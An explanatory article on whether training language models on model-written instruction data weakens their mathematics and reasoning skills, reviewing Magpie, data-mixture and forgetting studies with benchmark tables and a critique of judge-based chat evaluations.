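# Synthetic instruction data and the loss of mathematical and reasoning skill in language models

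## What is synthetic instruction data, and what counts as a loss of skill?

A large language model begins as a base model, a network trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next. A base model can continue a recipe or a proof, but it does not reliably answer questions, because a question on the web may be followed by another question instead of an answer. To turn it into an assistant, developers train it further on instructions paired with good answers. People wrote these pairs at first, but since about 2022 other language models have written many of them at a small fraction of the cost. Researchers call the model-written pairs synthetic instruction data.

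Assistants made this way often do very well in conversation, but several research teams have found that these models' scores in mathematics and reasoning drop, or rise less than those of comparable models. Whether this counts as a loss of skill depends a good deal on which model the assistants are compared with.

### From base model to assistant

The classic recipe comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI turned its base model GPT-3 into an assistant named InstructGPT. Contractors wrote example answers to instructions, and the team trained GPT-3 to reproduce them, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The contractors then ranked several answers to the same instruction, and the team trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. Finally, the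 team used reinforcement learning to train the assistant to give answers that the reward model scored higher. Many later projects replace the last two steps with preference tuning, which trains the assistant directly on pairs of better and worse answers.

SFT works by making a single quantity, the loss, as small as possible. For one training item it is

L(θ) = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; θ), summed over t = 1, …, T

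Here x is the instruction, and y₁ to y_T are the T tokens (words or pieces of words) of the training answer. θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training changes. p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; θ) is the probability the model assigns to the next token of the training answer, given the instruction and all earlier answer tokens. A token with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. Tokens that the model considered unlikely therefore have the most influence on training.

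The sum usually runs over the answer alone. *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022), for example, gives the instruction tokens a weight of zero. The formula doesn't measure whether the answer is true, so a student that reproduces a false answer perfectly has a loss near zero. It also weights every answer token equally, so in a 300-token answer, the one digit that makes it right or wrong is one of 300 terms.

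A model with a lower loss is not always a better assistant. Ouyang and colleagues found that their SFT models overfitted after one pass through the data: the loss on answers held back from training stopped improving. They still trained for 16 passes because people's ratings of the answers kept going up.

### How models write training data for other models

In synthetic data, the model that writes the answers is the teacher and the model that learns from them is the student. One model can be both. Wang and colleagues had GPT-3 write data for itself, starting from 175 tasks written by people. In each request, they gave GPT-3 eight example instructions, six from the human-written tasks and two from its own earlier output, and asked it for new ones. A filter removed any instruction whose wording overlapped too much with one already in the pool. The method produced 52,445 instructions. A team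 member checked a sample of 200 and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the outputs were correct. The team thought even the faulty items were useful for teaching a model to follow instructions, because most were in the right format or partly right. That defence is reasonable for instruction following but weaker for arithmetic.

*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) used the same 175 seeds but a stronger teacher, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, and a small student, Meta's LLaMA with 7 billion parameters. The 52,000 items cost less than $500 to generate. In a blind comparison on everyday tasks such as writing emails, the student won 90 times and its teacher 89. The student also learned to write short answers from its teacher, so its answers were shorter than ChatGPT's.

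Another way to get more data is to rewrite existing instructions to make them harder. *WizardLM* (2023) introduced *Evol-Instruct*, which prompts ChatGPT to add a constraint, deepen the question, make it more concrete, require more steps of reasoning, or complicate the input with something like a table or code. It also prompts ChatGPT to write new, rarer instructions from the same field. Each rewrite may add only 10 to 20 words, so difficulty grows slowly. Four rounds turned Alpaca's 52,000 items into 250,000, with ChatGPT also writing the answers.

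A filter then removed failures, defined as rewrites that added nothing or copied phrases from the prompt, short answers containing "sorry", and answers made only of punctuation and filler words. None of these rules tests whether an answer is correct, and the teacher presumably gets harder problems wrong more often. *WizardMath* (2023) applied the approach to mathematics, with a prompt that asks for changes to at least three components of a problem, such as its variables or conditions.

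In the last method, a teacher model answers existing prompts without changing them. *WizardLM* did this to make its comparison with Alpaca fair, replacing Alpaca's original answers with new ones from ChatGPT. Vicuna, another early assistant, was trained on 70,000 conversations with ChatGPT that users had shared online, so people wrote the questions and ChatGPT wrote the answers. In *Magpie*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) used neither seeds nor existing prompts. They gave an assistant only the marker that opens a user's turn and had it write the question as well as the answer.

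The seeds or prompts largely determine the mixture, meaning the shares of chat, mathematics, code and other material in the set. The mixture matters because different kinds of items train different things. For example, a chat item might pair a question about making a small kitchen feel larger with a teacher's reply that has a friendly opening, four tips under bold labels and an offer of more help. Many other tips would have worked as well. The style stays constant over thousands of such items, so the student mostly learns style, including how long to write, how to lay out a reply and when to stop.

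In an invented mathematics item, a baker fills 14 trays with 12 rolls each and sells three quarters of them, and the question is how many are left. The teacher writes that 14 × 12 = 168, that a quarter of 168 is 42, and that 42 rolls are left. The steps a model writes before its final answer are called a chain of thought. Here they leave the teacher little freedom. The student practises choosing the right operation and carrying its result forward. If the teacher had written 158 instead of 168, the SFT loss would have pushed the student just as strongly towards 158.

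*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) gave an early warning that style transfers more easily than substance. Models trained on ChatGPT's answers sounded as fluent and confident as ChatGPT, and human evaluators rated them well. But they were less factually accurate than ChatGPT, and broad imitation did not improve their scores on a test of factual questions and sometimes lowered them.

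### Chat benchmarks and mathematics tests

Two chat benchmarks recur throughout this research. The first, AlpacaEval 2, has 805 instructions. The tested model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, each answer every instruction. A judge model, also built on GPT-4 Turbo, then gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*). The win rate is the average of these probabilities.

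The judge likes long answers. When Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to be concise, its win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9%, and when they asked for as much detail as possible it was 64.3%. Their correction fits a statistical model to the judge's preferences:

probability of winning = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The model term represents the general quality of the two models, the length term the difference in their answers' lengths, and the instruction term the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length term to zero estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. With this length control, the same two prompts gave win rates of 41.9% and 51.6%. The length-controlled rate can still be gamed somewhat. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*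 (2024) moved one model's rate from 23% to 29% just by asking for different lengths.

Arena-Hard consists of 500 demanding prompts that Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, selected from 200,000 real user requests. The judge first writes its own answer, then rates the tested model's answer against a baseline's on a five-point scale. It does this twice, swapping the order of the two answers. Presentation affects scores here too. Asking Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct for more detail raised its score from 44.5 to 53.5, but the gain vanished once the scoring corrected for length and formatting. The benchmark is still in use, and *SP^2DPO* (2026), a paper on preference tuning, reports win rates on it, counting each tie as half a win.

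By contrast, a program grades the mathematics tests by comparing the final answer in the model's text with a known answer. GSM8K contains school word problems, MATH-500 contains 500 competition problems, and AIME is a hard American invitational examination. The style of a solution doesn't affect its mark, and neither does bad reasoning if the final answer is right. A correct answer can also count as wrong if the program fails to recognise its format.

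A chat judge compares two answers without an answer key. If it cannot solve the problem itself, it has little to go on except completeness, layout and tone. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Style Outweighs Substance* by degrading one model's answers in different ways and rescoring them on Arena-Hard. Making one important fact in each answer false cut the score by 13%. Compressing the answers cut it by 63%, although the rewriting instructions forbade removing facts, and a sarcastic tone cut it by 96%. The comparison is somewhat unfair because one false fact changes a text less than a complete rewrite does. To save money, the team also used a small judge model, GPT-4o-mini, which may miss errors that a better one would catch. Even so, a judge that scored mainly on correctness would be unlikely to produce these results.

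Chat benchmarks are still useful for predicting which answers people prefer, as their designers intended. The length-controlled AlpacaEval ranking has a correlation of 0.98 with that of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models. People also like thorough, well-organised answers, but preference is not the same as accuracy. Among eight leading models, Feuer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena, but only 0.51 and 0.40 between Arena-Hard and two collections of tests with answer keys. The exact figures deserve little weight because they come from only eight models. Still, a model's score can rise on one kind of test and fall on the other without either result being wrong.

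### The comparisons behind the word "degradation"

Suppose a team trains a base model on synthetic chat data and then gives it a mathematics test. All scores here are invented.

| Model | Mathematics score |
|---|---|
| Base model before training | 40 |
| Same base, synthetic chat data, halfway through training | 56 |
| Same base, synthetic chat data, end of training | 52 |
| Same base, a different dataset | 60 |
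| The maker's own assistant, from the same base | 75 |

The finished model scores 52, which is 12 points above its base, 23 below the maker's assistant, 8 below the model that learned from other data, and 4 below its own score at the halfway point. Depending on which of these comparisons it used, a paper could report "improved mathematics" or "degraded mathematics" without misstating a number.

Only a comparison with the base model can show that training as a whole made the model worse. Even then, an average score can hide losses. If the base model solved 40 of 100 problems and the finished model solves 52, the finished model may still fail on ten that the base model solved. Researchers call this forgetting, but the term describes only the model's answers, and the model may still have the ability even when it answers incorrectly.

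A student model scoring below the maker's own assistant is much weaker evidence of harm, because the maker has usually trained its assistant on far more data, much of it private. According to Xu and colleagues, Meta trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on more than 10 million examples and then applied preference tuning. A student that scores lower may have learned less without losing any skill.

Training the same base model on two datasets with the same settings is the cleanest way to isolate the effect of the data, though it shows only which dataset is better. Comparing a model with an earlier checkpoint from the same training run shows whether training went on too long.

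The older name for such losses is "alignment tax", which Wiktionary traces to a 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) measured the tax for a prompt that made models act as helpful assistants. They found that the prompt made small models write worse code and large models write better code. Ouyang and colleagues then applied the term to InstructGPT, which did worse than GPT-3 at reading comprehension, commonsense completion and translation. They greatly reduced these losses by mixing ordinary pretraining text back into the reinforcement learning.

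Later work applied the term "alignment tax" to a different comparison. In *Disperse-Then-Merge*, Fu, Cai and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on about 326,000 instruction items, some written by people and some by GPT-4. Its GSM8K score rose from 13.57 to 18.50, and it also finished above the base model on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. But its MMLU and BBH scores had begun to fall as it trained on the later part of the data, and Fu and colleagues call this late decline an alignment tax.

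## What did the Magpie experiments find?

*Magpie* provides a clear example of an assistant that converses well but does poorly at mathematics, because the paper reports both results. Xu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on 300,000 synthetic items, and the resulting model matched Meta's own assistant on a chat benchmark. In their limitations section, they also report "a performance degradation on math and reasoning benchmarks", which they attribute to a shortage of reasoning items in the data. The degradation is relative to Meta's assistant, not the base model.

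### How the method works

Developers train an assistant on conversations in a fixed format called a chat template. One marker opens the user's turn, normally followed by a person's question, and other markers close that turn and open the assistant's. Xu and colleagues sent Llama-3-Instruct only the opening marker. The most likely text after that marker is something a user would ask. In the paper's illustration, the model generates a question about which materials to use to build a nest. The team then sent the completed question back to the same model in the usual way and recorded the answer.

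Xu and colleagues report that the method produces good questions. This is a little surprising because the loss in supervised fine-tuning usually leaves out the instruction tokens, so an assistant isn't directly trained to write them. The researchers suspect that models retain some implicit memory of the instructions in their training data, but they leave the question to future research.

The team sampled the questions with high randomness for variety, and always took the most probable token when generating the answers. Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced 3 million items, called Magpie-Air, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct produced 1 million, called Magpie-Pro. A thousand items cost about 12 cents for Air and $1.10 for Pro. Llama-3-8B-Instruct classified more than half of the Magpie-Pro items as requests for information, followed by creative writing, advice, planning and mathematics.

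For the main experiments, the team cut each set to 300,000 items. Llama-3-8B-Instruct rated the quality and difficulty of every question, a reward model scored the answers, and a similarity check removed repeated questions. The team then kept the remaining items with the longest answers. No step compared mathematical answers with known solutions. Selecting for length may also have favored other topics over mathematics, since a correct solution to a word problem can be much shorter than an essay on travel planning.

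This filter may have improved chat performance while weakening other skills. It raised the Magpie-Pro student's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 21.65% to 25.08%. But on IFEval, where a program checks whether each answer obeys rules such as a word limit, the share of answers that obeyed every rule in the prompt fell from 33.8% to 29.8%. The paper gives no GSM8K score for the unfiltered data, so the filter's effect on mathematics is unknown.

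### Chat and mathematics scores

The team compared models trained on Magpie data with models trained on eight other public datasets. All of them started from the Llama-3-8B base model. ShareGPT and WildChat contain people's conversations with OpenAI's models. Evol-Instruct, UltraChat and GenQA are synthetic, and the OpenHermes and Tulu sets are compilations of many smaller datasets. The table's last row shows Meta's own assistant. The "booster" is a supplement of mathematics, code and reasoning items.

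| Training data | Items | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evol-Instruct | 143,000 | 8.52 | 5.1 | 42.91 |
| GenQA | 6.47 million | 9.05 | 3.0 | 43.14 |
| OpenHermes 1 | 243,000 | 9.94 | 4.4 | 47.16 |
| Magpie-Pro, filtered | 300,000 | 25.08 | 18.9 | 47.92 |
| ShareGPT | 112,000 | 9.73 | 6.5 | 48.67 |
| WildChat | 652,000 | 14.62 | 8.7 | 48.75 |
| UltraChat | 208,000 | 8.29 | 3.6 | 50.57 |
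| Magpie-Air, filtered | 300,000 | 22.66 | 14.9 | 52.24 |
| Tulu V2 | 326,000 | 9.91 | 5.4 | 58.07 |
| Magpie-Pro plus booster | 450,000 | not reported | not reported | 63.08 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 | 1 million | 12.89 | 8.2 | 67.02 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | over 10 million | 22.92 | 20.6 | 71.72 |

Xu and colleagues say that the Magpie-Pro student outperforms Meta's assistant on AlpacaEval 2. The student's win rate was 25.08% and the assistant's was 22.92%, each with a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. When the judge compared the two models' answers directly, the student's length-controlled win rate was 52.12%, and it scored slightly lower than the assistant on Arena-Hard. It seems fairer to call the two models about equal, which is still impressive because the student learned from less than 3% as many items and had no preference tuning.

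The same student trailed Meta's assistant mostly in mathematics. It was 24 points behind on GSM8K but less than four points behind on MMLU, the broad test of knowledge, and slightly ahead on tests of commonsense reasoning. Xu and colleagues averaged scores on seven tests with answer keys. The student's average was 61.58 and the assistant's was 66.13, and GSM8K alone accounts for three quarters of that difference.

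Magpie-Pro's mathematics score was not unusually low for a public dataset, though. Three of the eight other datasets produced lower GSM8K scores, and ShareGPT and WildChat were within a point. Its chat score was unusually high. Most of the other models were weak at both chat and mathematics, and the one trained on OpenHermes 2.5 was better than most of them at both. Across the eight datasets and the two filtered Magpie sets, the rank correlation between AlpacaEval 2 and GSM8K scores is about 0.3. This is weak but positive, whereas a trade-off between chat and mathematics would be expected to produce a negative correlation.

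Magpie also did better on some mathematical tasks graded by a judge model. WildBench has 1,024 tasks from real conversations with assistants, and the Magpie-Pro student outscored the students of the other datasets in every category, including mathematics and data. These tasks differ from the school word problems in GSM8K, so the two results don't contradict each other. But someone who relied only on judge-graded tests, even ones with a mathematics category, would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

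### What the students learned from their teachers

The Air experiment is the most informative about what a student learns from its teacher. The teacher was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which is also in the last row of the table. The student was the same size and came from the same base model, so it had the capacity to do everything the teacher did.

The student model picked up almost all of its teacher's manner of answering but lacked much of its mathematical skill. In conversation, the student nearly matched the teacher, with a length-controlled win rate of 22.66% against 22.92%. When a judge compared the two directly, the student's win rate was 49.27%. On GSM8K, a test of grade-school math problems, the student scored 52.24 and the teacher 71.72.

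The Magpie-Pro student learned from a larger teacher, with 70 billion parameters, but scored four points lower in mathematics than the Air student. The team filtered the two sets by different rules, so this gap doesn't show that the larger teacher was worse. The team kept only questions rated medium difficulty or above for Air, but accepted any difficulty for Pro. Pro also contained more creative writing before filtering. Either difference could have left Pro with less useful mathematics.

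Two further experiments show how much the chat score depended on the particular questions and answers. In one, the team kept the Air questions but had a different assistant of similar ability, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, write the answers. The student's win rate fell by about a third, from 22.66 to 15.01, so the choice of answering model seems to matter more than Xu and colleagues allow. They conclude that Magpie's success depends little on that choice, since the student still beat those trained on the other datasets.

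In the other experiment, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote 100,000 items by the older Self-Instruct method, which starts from example tasks. The student trained on these items had a win rate of 7.21, compared with 20.17 for training on 100,000 Magpie items from the same teacher. The choice of questions therefore mattered even more. Neither experiment included GSM8K, so the results don't show whether mathematical skill depends on the same choices.

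### Did the student lose anything?

The table of GSM8K scores has no row for the untuned Llama-3-8B, which is the comparison that matters here. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) provide a substitute in *Fixing It in Post*. They tested the base model of the next version, Llama-3.1-8B, on GSM8K with five worked examples in the prompt, as Xu and colleagues did, and it scored 50.64.

By that measure, the Magpie-Pro student was 2.7 points below its starting point and the Air student 1.6 points above it. Differences this small could easily be sampling error. The comparison is also imperfect because the two base models are not identical and the two teams did not score every test the same way. On HellaSwag, a commonsense test, the Llama-3.1 models score around 61 in one paper and the Llama-3 models around 80 in the other, which suggests different scoring rules. The MMLU scores are close, however,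 at 65.03 for the Llama-3.1 base and between 63 and 67 for all the public-data students.

Training on Magpie probably left the average GSM8K score about where it was. Meta's assistant scored 71.72, about 21 points above the substitute base score. If so, nearly all of the gap is improvement that Meta's training produced and Magpie's did not. The students may still have lost the ability to solve some problems, but Xu and colleagues did not compare the models problem by problem.

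Evol-Instruct and GenQA are more likely to have caused an actual loss, because the models trained on them scored more than seven points below the substitute. But the comparison is between two different base models tested by two different teams, so the gap is only suggestive evidence.

### Did the data contain too little mathematics?

Xu and colleagues attribute the weak reasoning scores to the small proportion of reasoning items, and they tested this by adding more. To get questions on a chosen subject, they put a short description before the marker that opens the user's turn, and the model then wrote a matching question. For mathematics, they described the model as an assistant that gives step-by-step help to a user who will ask complex mathematical questions. They used this method to generate the booster set, 150,000 items on mathematics, code and reasoning, and mixed it with the 300,000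 filtered Magpie-Pro items.

The score on GSM8K rose from 47.92 to 63.08, which closed almost two thirds of the gap to Meta's assistant. The score on a revised version of MMLU rose by four points. Scores fell slightly on two other tests, by 1.7 points on TruthfulQA and by 0.8 on ARC, a science test.

The booster's effect on conversation is unknown. The appendices give AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard scores for many variants of the data, including different sizes, filters and answer models, but not for this mixture. That omission is unfortunate because it leaves open whether one model can have both the chat score of 25 and the mathematics score of 63, which would be the interesting result.

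The experiment also changed both the amount of mathematics and the size of the training set. The mixture was 50% larger than the original set, so the student trained for longer. A proper control would have added 150,000 ordinary chat items instead. Still, size was probably not the main cause, because more general conversation doesn't seem to improve arithmetic much. GenQA had more than 20 times as many items as Magpie-Pro, but the model trained on it had a lower GSM8K score. WildChat had twice as many items as Magpie-Pro, and the models trained on the two sets scored within a point of each other.

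The team's experiment with code supports the same conclusion. They trained the Llama-3-8B base model on 100,000 Magpie items, all about programming. On HumanEval, a test that asks for short programs, the student solved 53.3% of the problems at the first attempt, compared with 55.7% for Meta's assistant. The Magpie data focused on programming and transferred that skill quite well. The teacher was the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, so the use of a stronger teacher may partly explain the result.

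### Amount against proportion

"Too little mathematics" can mean too few mathematics items or too small a share of them. A developer could add mathematics and keep all the chat data if the number matters, but would have to remove some of the chat data if the share matters.

Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning Data Composition*, had already separated the two on Meta's first LLaMA models. Their mathematics set had 110,000 model-written solutions to 7,500 GSM8K training questions. They combined it with 86,000 ShareGPT conversations and 20,000 programming items, and trained on between 1/256 of the data and all of it. The GSM8K scores for the 7-billion-parameter model were:

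| Mathematics solutions in training | Mathematics only | Mixed with chat and code |
|---|---|---|
| 430 | 12.70 | 14.78 |
| 1,720 | 22.71 | 25.77 |
| 6,883 | 35.90 | 32.97 |
| 27,535 | 43.37 | 41.98 |
| 110,142 | 49.10 | 47.53 |

In the right-hand column, mathematics always makes up about half of the data, yet the score more than triples. The number of solutions clearly matters a great deal, and much more than the other material. Chat and code items raised the score by two or three points when there were few solutions and lowered it by one to three when there were many.

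In a second experiment, Dong and colleagues tested the effect of the share of mathematics and code directly. They kept all the mathematics and code data and varied the chat data from 336 conversations to 86,060. The GSM8K score hardly changed. This suggests a small correction to the explanation by Xu and colleagues, because the problem seems to have been the small number of reasoning items, while the large amount of chat data did little harm.

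Chat ability, by contrast, improved mostly with the first thousand or so conversations in Dong and colleagues' experiments, and slowly after that. They measured it with MT-Bench, an older chat benchmark on which GPT-4 grades the answers. The pattern is milder in Magpie, where 100,000 filtered Magpie-Pro items gave a win rate of 20.47 and tripling the data raised it to 25.08. A general chat dataset can therefore make a model good at conversation long before it contains enough mathematics to make the model good at calculation. I would expect this difference to produce something like the Magpie result even if chat data did no damage.

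The curve is a limited guide to mathematics in general. Dong and colleagues built their mathematics set from GSM8K's training questions, so the student practised the same kind of problem it was tested on. On MATH, a collection of harder competition problems, the student trained on all 110,000 solutions and no other data scored only 4.4%.

The mathematics already in the chat data may have been a slight hindrance. When Dong and colleagues removed conversations about mathematics and code from ShareGPT, the datasets conflicted somewhat less at the largest size. They suggest that these conversations differ in form from the specialised data and act as noise.

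### Mixtures on newer models

The first LLaMA models had little mathematical knowledge before fine-tuning, so the same pattern might not hold for their successors. *Fixing It in Post* provides a check by comparing two large public datasets, Tulu 3 and SmolTalk. For each base model, Djuhera and colleagues used the same training settings with both datasets. They used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to label every item by topic, with an extended version of Magpie's labelling prompts. Mathematics made up 36% of Tulu 3's 940,000 items (about 340,000) and 23% of SmolTalk's 1.04 million (about 240,000).

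Training on Tulu 3 raised Llama-3.1-8B's GSM8K score from 50.64 to 74.37, and training on SmolTalk raised it to 74.75. Both datasets contain a lot of synthetic data, so synthetic data evidently doesn't in itself prevent mathematical improvement. Tulu 3 has a larger share of mathematics, but this gave it no advantage on GSM8K. Djuhera and colleagues repeated the comparison on four smaller base models, and SmolTalk scored higher on GSM8K with all of them. On the harder MATH problems, Tulu 3 scored higher with four of the five models. Past a few hundred thousand items, the kind of mathematics in a dataset probably matters more than the share of mathematics.

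The number of items still mattered. The team also trained Llama-3.1-8B on samples of about a tenth of each dataset, keeping the mixture the same. The GSM8K score was 65.88 with the Tulu 3 sample and 67.70 with the SmolTalk sample, seven to nine points below the scores with the full datasets. This agrees with what Dong and colleagues found on the older models.

These samples also give some reason to doubt that a shortage of mathematics fully explains Magpie's results. The SmolTalk sample had only about 23,000 mathematics items, yet the model trained on it scored higher than the model trained on Magpie-Pro and all 150,000 booster items. The comparison is rough because the base models and training settings differ. But if a small amount of one kind of mathematics data helps more than a large amount of another, the quality or form of the solutions must matter too.

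Djuhera and colleagues then tried to build a better mixture from the two datasets. They kept only the sampled items with excellent questions and highly rated answers, about 80,000 in all. Llama-3.1-8B trained on this mixture scored 66.64 on GSM8K, between its scores with the two original samples, and its HumanEval score was lower than with either. The strict selection had removed many of the requests for information, which made up 12% of the mixture, compared with 25% of Tulu 3 and 20% of SmolTalk.

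Djuhera and colleagues relaxed the rules for the affected topics, which restored 3,000 items. The GSM8K score rose by almost three points to 69.45, and the HumanEval score recovered to 51.22. The gain in arithmetic is odd because the restored items were few and were chosen to restore other topics. The team thinks these items teach the model to follow instructions, which helps with other tasks. The gain could also be due to chance, and the MATH score didn't change.

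Applying the same recipe to the full datasets produced TuluTalk, which has 808,000 items. It averaged 51.62 over 14 tests, slightly above SmolTalk's 51.38 and Tulu 3's 50.32. On GSM8K it scored 74.84, about the same as the other two. Its main advantage is size, as it is 14% smaller than Tulu 3 and 23% smaller than SmolTalk.

Djuhera and colleagues' GSM8K results don't really support their conclusion that quality drives performance more than quantity does. When they joined the two datasets without any selection, Llama-3.1-8B scored 77.03, its best result in the study. SmolLM2-1.7B, the second-smallest model, also did best with the joined data, scoring 56.07 compared with 54.13 for TuluTalk. On MATH, which has harder problems, the joined data did worse than TuluTalk on both models.

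The study also shows that a large general dataset sometimes does little for mathematics. Orca-AgentInstruct covers tasks from creative writing to coding, and the team describes it as similar in size to the other two datasets. Training on it raised Llama-3.1-8B's GSM8K score by ten points, but SmolLM2-1.7B scored 29.34, compared with 29.64 for the base model.

### Teaching mathematics or bringing it back

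All of these mixtures present mathematics and chat together. Dong and colleagues also trained LLaMA-7B on mathematics and code first and on ShareGPT afterwards, and found a large loss. The resulting model scored 32.60 on GSM8K, compared with 47.53 for a model trained on all the data at once and 49.10 for one trained only on mathematics.

They then repeated the procedure, adding 1/256 of the specialised data to the chat stage, or 430 mathematics solutions and 78 programming items among 86,000 conversations. The GSM8K score rose to 41.92, and the MT-Bench score rose slightly, from 6.02 to 6.08. On the 33-billion-parameter model, the same addition raised the GSM8K score from 44.24 to 56.36, almost back to the 57.91 it reached with mathematics alone.

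So few solutions can hardly have retaught the skill from scratch, since 430 solutions alone gave LLaMA-7B a score of only 12.70. The model must have kept much of what it learned in the first stage through the chat training, in a form that a few solutions could restore.

Llama-3-8B also learned its mathematics during pretraining, before training mostly on chat. The 150,000 extra items in Magpie's booster may have taught it new mathematics or helped it use what it already knew. Xu and colleagues tested only one booster size. Testing a series of much smaller ones would help to separate the two explanations, because a few items should be enough to remind the model of what it knows but not to teach it new mathematics.

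## How common is the loss?

The Magpie students were research models, and their mathematical skill probably changed little. Measuring how often training makes models worse requires comparing many released models with the versions they came from. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) compared nearly 30 such pairs in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*. They found that after ordinary instruction tuning, models get some questions wrong that they previously answered correctly, but improve clearly in mathematics. Developers have also reported losses at larger scale, mostly between the later stages of training.

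### Counting lost and gained answers

An average can hide forgetting, so Harmon and colleagues check each question separately. They measure forgetting as the share of all questions whose answers went from right to wrong during training, and backward transfer as the share whose answers went from wrong to right.

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly before training and 65 afterwards. Its score has risen by five points, but it may have lost 10 correct answers and gained 15. In that case, forgetting is 10% and backward transfer is 15%.

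Most of the tests in the study are multiple-choice, so some of these changes are luck. The correction assumes that a model either knows the answer or picks one of the k options at random. If a is the accuracy before training and b the accuracy afterwards, the forgetting expected from chance is

F_chance = (1 − a)/(k − 1) × (1 − b)

The first factor estimates the share of questions that the model got right by guessing. With four options and an accuracy of 60%, this estimate is 0.40/3, or 13.3%. The second factor is the share of questions the model gets wrong after training, here 35%. Their product is 4.7%. Subtracting it lowers forgetting from 10% to 5.3% and backward transfer from 15% to 10.3%.

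The correction may be too small. Suppose a model scores 60% both before and after training, and training has not changed it at all. Under the formula's assumptions, it knows about 47 answers in 100 and guesses the other 53. If it guesses afresh each time, about 10 correct answers will become wrong, but the formula subtracts only 5.3. It subtracts too little because it assumes that questions the model guessed at before training are no harder than average for it afterwards. Real models guess less randomly, so the problem is smaller, but corrected figures of up to about 5% may still be mostly noise.

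Harmon and colleagues checked their results with a stricter count, which treats an answer as lost only if the model was right in two runs before training and wrong in two runs afterwards. The overall pattern stayed the same.

### What instruction tuning costs

The study includes Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1, for which the companies released both the base models and their own assistants. For the 2026 conference version, Harmon and colleagues added six mathematics tests, including MATH-500 and two years of AIME. The model must write its own answer on these tests, so guessing hardly affects the scores. The table gives percentages of all questions, with the multiple-choice figures corrected for guessing.

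| Assistant, compared with its base | All multiple-choice: lost | Multiple-choice mathematics: lost | Gained | Written mathematics: solved before | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 8.5 | 7.7 | 18.9 | 8.4 | 2.5 | 14.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.2 | 4.2 | 19.0 | 12.8 | 2.6 | 18.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 8.0 | 6.2 | 17.8 | 14.5 | 2.8 | 21.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 6.7 | 4.5 | 15.9 | 18.7 | 3.9 | 18.6 |
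| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.8 | 7.3 | 19.3 | 3.7 | 1.6 | 11.8 |

Harmon and colleagues call forgetting low if it is under 10% and moderate between 10% and 20%. By that standard, all five assistants showed low forgetting in mathematics. They gained roughly 2.5 to 4.5 times as much as they lost on the multiple-choice questions and 5 to 8 times as much on the written ones. Some of the gain is probably skill that the base models already had but did not show without careful prompting.

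The losses look larger as a share of the problems the base models could solve. Llama 3.1's base model solved only 3.7% of the written problems, and the assistant failed on more than two fifths of those. For the Qwen2.5 models, the share was between a fifth and a third. The team sampled the answers with some randomness, so an unchanged model may solve a hard problem once and fail it the next time. Still, a low forgetting score can simply mean that the base model solved few problems to begin with.

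Larger models generally forgot less. The trend was mild for the ordinary Qwen2.5 assistants and stronger for the versions specialised in programming, whose forgetting fell from 13.0% at 3 billion parameters to 8.4% at 32 billion. Written mathematics was an exception, as the larger Qwen2.5 models lost slightly more correct answers, though they also had more correct answers to begin with.

The heaviest losses were outside mathematics. In a category the team calls culture, Llama 3.1 lost 25.3% and the Qwen2.5 models lost between 11.7% and 16.5%. But this category has only two tests, one about sports and one about recommending films, so the results are weak evidence about culture.

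The most direct evidence on synthetic data comes from DeepSeek's R1-Distill models, which were trained on answers from a larger reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. The version built on Llama 3.1 8B lost 0.6% of the written mathematics problems and gained 49.2%. It solved about 52%, compared with 14% for Meta's own assistant from the same base. Synthetic data can therefore greatly improve mathematical skill if the teacher model is good at mathematics and the data contains plenty of it.

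### Why small experiments look worse

Earlier academic work often found severe forgetting. Harmon and colleagues cite *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs During Continual Fine-tuning*, in which Luo and colleagues fine-tuned models with up to 7 billion parameters in a series of steps. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by about 10%, and forgetting grew with model size.

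Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024) give an early example involving mathematics in *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They fine-tuned three finished assistants, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, separately on medical examination questions, commonsense reading questions and GSM8K. The data was not mainly synthetic, and only the GSM8K training answers included reasoning steps.

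After fine-tuning, all three models were less accurate on GSM8K when they reasoned step by step. Fine-tuning generally damaged Llama more than GPT-4. Lobo and colleagues suggest that larger models need smaller weight changes to learn a new task. Their experiment can't settle this, because they trained a compressed version of Llama themselves and used OpenAI's service for the other two. They also noticed that the fine-tuned Llama often wrote poor chains of thought, which is not very surprising because it had just been trained to answer without them.

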